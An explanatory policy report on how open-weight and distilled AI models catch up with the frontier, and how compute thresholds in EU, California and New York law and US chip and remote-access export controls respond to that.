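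A few months are enough for some defences, such as a software company using a frontier model to find and fix flaws in its own code, but not for organisations that replace equipment slowly or can't easily take it out of service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that the same open models help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Both can be right, because small hospitals often lack the staff that a technology company has to use such a model.

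So far, there is little sign of widespread harm to individuals. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase after the launch of Claude Fable 5. These polls are weak evidence about the lag. Open models are 6 to 7 months behind, so none would have matched Fable 5 by September, and the polls mainly cover a period when the ability was still behind a company's safeguards. They would also miss attacks on companies and governments. Axios mentions one such attack, an automated one on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

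### When a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm

Having the best model helps most when attack and defence compete directly, because a better model can then beat a weaker one. But some harms require only a certain level of ability, no matter how good the best model is.

An October 2026 report by Epoch AI describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the source code before users receive the update, and the model used those fixes to work out what had been wrong. A victim would only have to click once. An attacker could therefore use a model that is behind the frontier, as long as it is capable enough and the victim hasn't updated yet.

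Better models help defenders only partly. They can find more weaknesses, but each published fix gives attackers another clue. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it is a more reliable defence, and it doesn't depend on who owns the best model. GLM-5.3 is not known to run on a laptop at a useful speed. If laptop models keep improving as they did in 2026, they could reach GLM-5.3's level during 2027, unless the task is too long for them.

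Biological harms may be harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The outcome then depends on the access effect, meaning how efficiency gains let more people use the weaker model. The lag before that model reaches cheap hardware only gives defenders time to prepare.

The remaining defences are outside the model. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, so that knowledge alone isn't enough to cause harm. They accept that oversight of compute and defensive uses of AI may both be inadequate for the most dangerous abilities, and that governments may need ways to restrict these abilities before they spread. For open-weight models, restrictions have to come before release, because no one can recall downloaded copies.

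## Legal thresholds based on training compute

Training compute is one of the few things regulators can measure about a model before its release. Developers have to reserve chips well ahead of a large training run, so they know before training starts roughly how many FLOP it will take. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a trained model and skilled people. Regulators therefore use a compute threshold as an easy first filter to pick out a few models for closer scrutiny.

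*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, attributes two other advantages to compute. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much compute a developer used without seeing its trade secrets. And because compute is expensive, the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. The study recommends using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advises against using them to track a fixed level of ability over time.

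### The rules in December 2026

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's size | Any | Main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can designate them | Not covered | Not covered |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

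#### The European Union

The EU also has a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, an amount typical for a model with about a billion parameters. Its developer has to document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

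Article 51 of the AI Act sets the higher threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. A model above it is presumed to match or exceed the most advanced models and therefore to pose "systemic risk", meaning possible serious harm across the EU market or society. Its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it is open-source. The threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026.

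The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which it may know before training starts. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such a model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to the guidelines, that standard changes as the field advances, so a laptop model that only matches the most advanced models of two years ago doesn't meet it on capabilities alone. The Commission would have to show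 that the model's impact was equivalent, for example because many people used it.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any developer of such a model has to publish a basic report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. The legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might also become dangerous, which might require another law.

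New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending bill's definitions closely follow California's (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), but the deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

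#### Federal action

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A bipartisan House draft bill would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

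### What counts as training compute

Laws differ on how much of a teacher model's compute the developer of a distilled model must count. The Commission's guidelines cover the question in detail but do not bind courts. The two state laws address it in one sentence.

| Compute used for | EU, for the 10²⁵ threshold | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
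| Earlier training of weights that the new model starts from | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |

For reasoning models, it matters whether a threshold counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it made Grok 4. A rule that counted only pre-training would have missed about half of the total.

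The EU exclusion for teacher models is limited because the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model. The Commission cites distillation and quantization as examples of why models are hard to separate. If a company shrinks its own systemic-risk model to fit on a laptop, the small version probably remains subject to the same duties. It is less clear whether those duties apply if the company pre-trains a separate small model and uses the large one only as a teacher.

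In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Compressing such a model to run on a phone, or fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards, would take far less. The state laws have a similar gap, because a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model.

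#### A small distilled model

Retraining Inkling 2 Mini on a trillion tokens, at 5.4 billion parameter uses per token, shows how far below the thresholds distillation can be:

6 × (5.4 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10²² FLOP

This is about 300 times below the EU threshold and 3,000 times below those in California and New York. A developer who mistakenly used the model's 26.4 billion total parameters would get 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is five times too high. Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard way to measure training compute across different model designs.

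In the EU, the developer would also have to count the compute used to generate the trillion tokens if they were private. Generating them with a teacher model the size of Inkling 2 Small would roughly double the total, to 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer had kept only one in ten of the tokens the teacher wrote, generating them all would have taken 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and the threshold would still be 27 times the total.

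The earlier training of the model's own weights also counts toward the total compute, and may be the largest part of it. Thinking Machines hasn't published how much compute that training used. If the model had trained on 30 trillion tokens with the same compute per token, the earlier training would have taken 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That would put the model well above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, but still at only about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

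Such small runs are also hard to detect. The Commission lets developers estimate compute from their hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Running at 40% of their peak speed, 1,000 chips about as fast as an Nvidia H100 (10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak) would finish the trillion-token retraining in 22.5 hours but would need 289 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters to find undeclared training runs. This could work for a run that takes most of a year, but a one-day run would look like ordinary use.

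#### Whether to count the teacher

Counting the teacher's training compute would bring many distilled models above the thresholds. It would also group together models with very different abilities. Anyone who fine-tuned a tiny model on published traces from a large one would have to count all of the large model's training compute, even though the tiny model might have learned only some mathematics. Developers often wouldn't know the total, since companies rarely publish their training compute and AI-written text is now common on the web.

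New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The amended definitions do not include this clause.

The original clause would have had little effect on laptop models anyway. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used to estimate the cost of its training, $5 million pays for 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the chips in the example above. Retraining a model like Inkling 2 Mini would take 22,500 chip-hours and cost $45,000, less than a hundredth of the $5 million limit.

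### How a fixed ability falls below a threshold

Efficiency gains also bring abilities below a fixed threshold without any distillation. At the sixfold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take this much in two years:

10²⁵ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The rate is uncertain, so the table also shows slower and faster ones.

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
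|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²² |

At any of these rates, an ability that requires slightly more training compute than the threshold soon becomes available in models below it. Regulators have more time if the ability requires far more compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, efficiency gains of sixfold a year should have taken just over a year to bring the compute needed to match GPT-5 below 10²⁵ FLOP, but Kimi K2.5 nearly matched it within six months using a little over half that amount.

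This is the access effect applied to a legal limit. The first model with a new ability may be well above the threshold, so regulators can learn about the ability when it appears. But they get no automatic notice of later models that match it using less training compute than the threshold.

### More inference compute after training

Thresholds can also miss ability that comes from using more compute after training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. It still falls below every current threshold for advanced models, because the compute used to answer requests doesn't count.

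The example is uncertain because Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. A 10,000-fold increase is four such steps, so it would be equivalent to between 3⁴ = 81 and 10⁴ = 10,000 times more pre-training compute. The model would then perform like one trained with between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP. The low end is above the EU threshold but just below the American ones.

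A direct answer of 300 tokens would grow to 3 million tokens with a 10,000-fold increase, and a laptop generating 26 tokens per second would take about 32 hours to produce them. That is too slow for everyday use, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer could wait that long.

The main limit is that these gains often plateau. Ord writes that getting past a plateau takes substantial research and engineering, so the owner of a small model can't just leave it running and expect frontier results. But newer models can use more compute before they plateau. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, based on o3, may well outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

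Large models can also use more inference compute, which is one reason Ord doesn't call for dropping thresholds. Regulators who test a model should give it a lot of inference compute, or they will underestimate what a determined user could get from it. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

### The case against thresholds and the case for them

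The best-known case against compute thresholds is a 2024 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get more from smaller models. She also argued that no one can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so a fixed threshold has little scientific basis. She concluded that thresholds in their current form would probably fail to reduce risk.

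*Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), warns that thresholds could favour particular technologies and business models while failing to measure the true level of risk. The paper discloses that Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, gave support or input to the project (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025).

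In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) acknowledge that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. They argue that a threshold should only decide which models regulators examine more closely, not which safety measures a model needs. They consider compute the best measure available for that purpose because it is related to a model's ability, and regulators can measure it early and check it from outside. An alternative would have to do better on all of these points.

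Much of this disagreement is about what thresholds are for. If compute still accounts for a large part of the progress in the best scores, as the evidence on the frontier suggests, Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds mostly holds. New abilities are most likely to appear in the models trained with the most compute, and there are few enough of these models for regulators to examine.

Hooker's criticism holds for dangerous abilities that already exist. A model below the threshold can have any ability that a model above it had a year or two earlier, and a good teacher model or more inference compute can shorten that delay. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold will therefore become a less reliable boundary between dangerous and safe models every year.

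Even the limited defence works only if the threshold is set at the right level. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, a frontier model, was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have put it outside the definitions in the California and New York laws. The estimate may be wrong, and later models may well use more. But if a developer can reach the frontier with better post-training, a threshold set close to the largest training runs can miss the kind of model it is meant to cover.

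The state laws cover only models designed for general use, and the EU's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models. A narrow scientific tool, such as a protein-design model, would be exempt from both however much compute its developer used. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but neither the EU nor the two states have adopted anything similar.

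### Proposed repairs

| Repair | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold as methods improve | Many more models to assess | Soon covers ordinary small models |
| Raise it as training runs grow | Little extra work | Ignores older abilities as they spread |
| Add a lower threshold for reasoning models | More models and a more complicated rule | Still misses many distilled models |
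| Test abilities directly | Experts and computing for every model | Results come late and depend on the test |
| Regulate developers | Oversight of a company's wider work | Misses small developers |

#### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold is the most direct response to better methods. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 2.8 × 10²³ within two years to keep covering the same ability. The Commission's guidelines list the training compute of eight small models. Two already exceed that level, although they have only 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters and either would fit easily on a phone. Regulators would have to examine a growing number of models like these every year, most of them harmless.

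Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the lower figure includes too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute. They acknowledge that better methods are a reason to lower a threshold. But there are also reasons to raise it, since society may learn to defend itself against a given ability and regulators can assess only a limited number of models.

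The two approaches soon produce very different thresholds. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold tied to them would rise from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. That is nearly 600 times the level needed by then to keep covering a fixed ability. A single threshold cannot do both, and Erben and colleagues choose to tie theirs to the largest runs.

The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. In California, a state department has to recommend whether to update the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

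#### A second threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference compute. The lower threshold would directly address models that gain much of their ability after pre-training. Ord also warns that it would complicate the rules and blur a clear boundary.

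The proposal has also become less selective since October 2025, because most capable models can now reason at length and the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them. It would cover some models that run on laptops but not others. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which implies about 36 trillion training tokens by the rule of thumb. A dense model with 27 billion parameters trained on that many tokens would take 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be covered. Inkling 2 Mini would cross 10²⁴ FLOP only if it had trained on more than about 31 trillion tokens in total.

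#### Tests of ability

Regulators could instead test what a model can do, which is closer to what they want to know. They would then treat a distilled model and a much larger one alike if both could do the same harmful task. Ord notes that the EU could move toward such tests under its existing law, because the Commission can designate models for their capabilities and add benchmarks to its criteria. California would have to change its law to do the same.

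Testing lacks many of the advantages of measuring compute. Regulators can test a model only once it exists, and they need experts and a large inference budget for each one. The result can also depend on the budget, as it did in the Lyptus study of cyber tasks, so a model that passes a safety test with a small budget might fail it with a larger one.

Testing after release is a particular problem for open-weight models. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but people will already have copies, so the results would mainly help defenders know what to prepare for. Testing every small model before release would avoid this problem but would burden thousands of developers whose models pose little risk.

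Erben and colleagues propose a cheaper combination, in which regulators look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They intend this to identify developers who under-report. It could also help the Commission decide which models below the threshold to test, though distilled models would stand out even if their developers had reported compute correctly.

#### Rules based on the developer

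A law can also apply to companies rather than individual models, for example companies whose AI spending or revenue exceeds a set amount. Such a company would have to manage the risks of all its advanced work, including small models and systems it uses only internally. Ord sees this as a possible way to address secrecy about internal models, since the EU threshold requires oversight only when a developer puts a model on the market.

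California and New York require larger developers to report on risks from internal use, but most duties still apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those duties would not cover a small model that the same company trained separately. New York originally defined a large developer by how much it had spent on computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this with a revenue test, which is simpler to check but is a weaker indicator of what a company can train.

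A revenue test costs small companies little, and efficiency gains don't weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold. But a company with little revenue can still release a capable model, and so can a non-profit or a group of volunteers with none. Any rule aimed at large companies would exempt a small team like DeepScaleR's. That is reasonable for a mathematics model, but the rule would also exempt a small team that trained a model for cyberattacks.

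## Controls on chips and remote computing

A government can enforce compute thresholds only on developers under its authority. Chip controls limit the supply of hardware, so the United States can use them against companies that do not report to American regulators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Since 2022 it has used this power mainly to stop Chinese companies from getting the computing power they need for frontier models.

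### Which chips need a licence

The main measure in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them.

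Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is subject to the controls. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they aren't designed or marketed for data centres. Some data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 are also controlled, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of 250 mm² has a density of 6.4, above the limit of 5.92. Without the density test, a maker could sell several small, fast chips in place of one large one.

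These TPP figures follow from the makers' published speeds:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit of a typical new laptop (40 trillion 8-bit operations per second) | 320 | varies | Outside the controls |
| GeForce RTX 5080 | about 3,600 | 960 GB/s | Outside the controls |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | about 1,800 GB/s | Controlled |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
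| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | Licence normally refused |

The top gaming cards are the only consumer products that come near the limit. The RTX 4090 exceeded it, so Nvidia planned a slower version for China, according to TweakTown's *China gets the D with new NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 D*. Wccftech's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA’s RTX 5090 D v2* reports that new US rules soon ended sales of the first Chinese version of its successor, the RTX 5090, and that China itself then blocked the second. Nvidia had limited the second version's AI calculation speed in firmware and cut its memory to 24 GB, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China*. Chinese buyers can still get the RTX 5080, Asia Times reports.

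These limits do little to keep small reasoning models out of China. Inkling 2 Mini, at about 20 GB, would fit even on the downgraded card.

TPP is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs a reasoning model, because memory bandwidth usually limits how fast the chip generates tokens. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes how Nvidia adapted to each rule. BIS controlled the H100 in 2022, and Nvidia offered China the H800. BIS controlled the H800 a year later, and Nvidia offered the H20. The H20 had about a seventh of the H100's TPP but slightly more memory bandwidth, so it was weak for training but good for inference. BIS controlled the H20 in 2025, then granted a licence for sales that July.

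The newer rules do consider bandwidth. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell chips to China if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. That includes the H200 but not the B200. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen remote users. The policy follows a deal in which the US government receives a 25% payment, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

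Wccftech puts the approved purchases at up to 75,000 H200s. If each ran at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, together they could match Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute in 25 days. A licensing decision can therefore weaken the controls more quickly than better methods do. China's government has itself held back such sales by urging companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

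### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014. By 2023, BIS was concerned that China could use rented computing to undermine the chip controls.

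BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews each application individually.

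A data centre that later starts serving such customers needs a licence at that point. Centres that already serve them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one. The rule exempts recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. US companies operating there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

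Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, added up across one data centre or several linked ones. In H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny by frontier standards. The largest AI cluster had more than 200,000 chips in March 2025, according to Allen's (2025) testimony to the US Senate. But 760 H100s could finish the trillion-token retraining of a model like Inkling 2 Mini in about 30 hours. The rule therefore covers the training of frontier models but not most work on small ones.

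BIS (2026) says the aim is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. How well this works will depend on what exporters and data centres find out about their customers' owners, and on how many licences BIS grants. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals are contestable. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

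### DeepSeek and the claim that efficiency had beaten the controls

The best-known case against chip controls began with DeepSeek's V3, the model from which the company made R1. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 put the training cost at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at $2 an hour. With 2,048 chips, that took about eight weeks. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

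6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The $5.576 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and experiments, and a rental price is lower than what a company has to spend to own the chips. Buying 2,048 chips at $25,000 each, the bottom of the range Allen gives for leading AI chips in 2025, would cost $51 million.

When R1 roughly matched o1 in January 2025, many commentators concluded that efficiency gains had made the controls ineffective, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply. Some argued that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. V3 was indeed efficient. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3 took, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before V3 and did worse on most tests.

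#### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that training costs were already falling about fourfold a year and that V3 came close to US models seven to ten months older, so V3 was roughly on trend. Developers also tend to spend such savings on better models instead of cutting their budgets, which is the performance effect.

Amodei thought R1 had come at an unusual moment, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was "a new focus of scaling" (quoted in Ord) and a small amount of it still produced large gains. Amodei expected those gains to become expensive, and predicted that the most advanced models would need millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and benefits from the controls, so the argument needs checking against later events.

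#### Heim's reply

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, emphasized that DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, because BIS didn't control that chip until late 2023. Nvidia had slowed the connections between H800s but left their arithmetic as fast as the H100's. V3 was therefore evidence that the rule was badly drawn, and weaker evidence about how well a stricter one would work.

Heim also pointed out that controls take years to have their full effect, because companies keep using the chips they already own. A company short of chips may train one good model but still struggle to run experiments for the next one or to serve many users. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was the bans on chip shipments, not money.

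### Evidence since the dispute

Chinese developers have kept up better than Amodei's argument implies. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and they stayed within months of the frontier in 2026. Some, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, did so with far less training compute.

Chinese developers have relied on more than efficiency. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies are both acting against methods these developers have long used, including renting chips abroad and distilling American models.

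The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Longer gaps matter even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before:

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

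For a company whose models are five months behind on release day, the average lag would rise from 8 months to 11. Ahmed (2026) similarly warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

Moonshot's estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes a complete cut-off, although BIS may still grant licences. It is also a forecast, so it can't show that the rule has worked. Still, it is good evidence against the claim that efficiency has made chips unimportant, because Moonshot is one of the most efficient developers.

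#### Restrictions on distillation

Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange was as long as DeepSeek's mathematics examples, about 6,100 tokens, the total would be nearly 100 billion tokens, or 24 times as much reasoning text as DeepSeek used for its six student models.

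Restrictions on distillation support chip controls, because a company that can't copy a strong teacher model has to train one, which takes many more chips. But the restrictions are hard to enforce, because a company can keep opening new accounts and Anthropic can't recall text that others have already collected. They also don't affect open-weight teachers, which were good enough to train most of the small models described earlier.

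#### Chinese chips

Another objection is that the controls help China's own chip industry. CSIS cites a projection by the research company TrendForce that Chinese makers will have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share doesn't show how much computing power China has gained, because it also rises when imports fall. Over many years, however, a strong Chinese industry would leave the United States with less to control.

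### What chip controls can and can't affect

Much of the disagreement disappears when the uses of computing are separated:

| Use | Rough computing needed | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model or a strong new teacher | 10²⁵ FLOP or more, on thousands of chips | Strong |
| Serving millions of people or running large teams of agents | Thousands of chips, all the time | Strong, but weaker if the work is spread over many sites |
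| Retraining a laptop-size model on a trillion tokens | 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 760 H100s for 30 hours | Weak |
| Running a downloaded model on a laptop already sold | One laptop | None |

The difference between the second and last rows is mostly one of volume. By the bandwidth rule, a MacBook Air can generate at most 38 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. A B200 serving 100 users can generate about 11,700 with the same model at 16 bits, and a typical server has eight such chips. Over a full day:

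- Laptop: 38 × 86,400 ≈ 3.3 million tokens.
- Server: 8 × 11,700 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 billion tokens.

The server generates about as many tokens as 2,500 laptops. At 10,000 tokens per reasoning trace, it could produce at most 810,000 traces a day, compared with 330 for one laptop. Real output would be lower for both.

The laptop is enough for a criminal who wants a few dangerous answers. A government that wants to search millions of programs for weaknesses, or a company with millions of customers, needs the server. A million MacBook Airs could match about 400 servers, but only if someone could organise their owners.

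#### Stolen and open weights

Ord uses a similar argument to suggest that model weights may become less valuable on their own. Suppose the compute used to train frontier models stays at about GPT-5's level, and developers get better results by using 100 times as much inference compute. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but must still pay for inference, which is now most of the total cost. A given set of chips can also run only one-hundredth as many copies of the model.

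The same applies to open-weight models. If an answer that used to take 10,000 tokens takes a million, a MacBook Air needs more than seven hours to write it. Producing 10,000 such answers a day requires about 3,000 of these laptops, or slightly more than one eight-chip server. Chip controls therefore become more useful against large-scale use as models rely more on inference.

Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information for chemical or biological weapons. Heavy inference lets more models reach a dangerous level on those tasks, and chip controls don't help with that risk.

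#### Inference at many sites

Inference also depends less on centralised infrastructure. A large pre-training run works best in one place, because the chips constantly exchange results. Requests from different users don't depend on one another, so a company can handle them at many smaller sites. Ord expects this to reduce the need for huge single data centres.

That would make monitoring harder. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, while 100 sites with 1,000 chips each could pass for ordinary data centres. The November rule counts linked centres together, but sites that handle separate requests don't need to be linked in the way the rule describes. A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of several unlinked centres and run a large number of agents without any one centre passing the limit.

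### Proposals that anticipate better methods

As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given ability, so each smuggled or rented chip matters more. Governments and researchers have proposed several responses.

#### Location checks on chips

The Congressional Research Service lists two companion bills, H.R. 3447 and S. 1705, that would require the Commerce Department to set standards for security mechanisms in chips. The main candidate is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

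maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. A chip sold to a company in Singapore and smuggled to Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

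The check works only if the key stays inside the chip, and a skilled attacker might extract it. The check also can't identify who is using the chip or for what, so it would miss a Chinese company that rents computing from a legitimate data centre abroad. Buyers may distrust chips with such features. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 in 2025, and similar worries could push more customers to Chinese chips.

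#### Controls on model weights

Governments could also control the models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced that exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would require a licence, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes. This requirement was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under which BIS also planned to require licences for advanced chip exports worldwide. BIS never enforced the rule and formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

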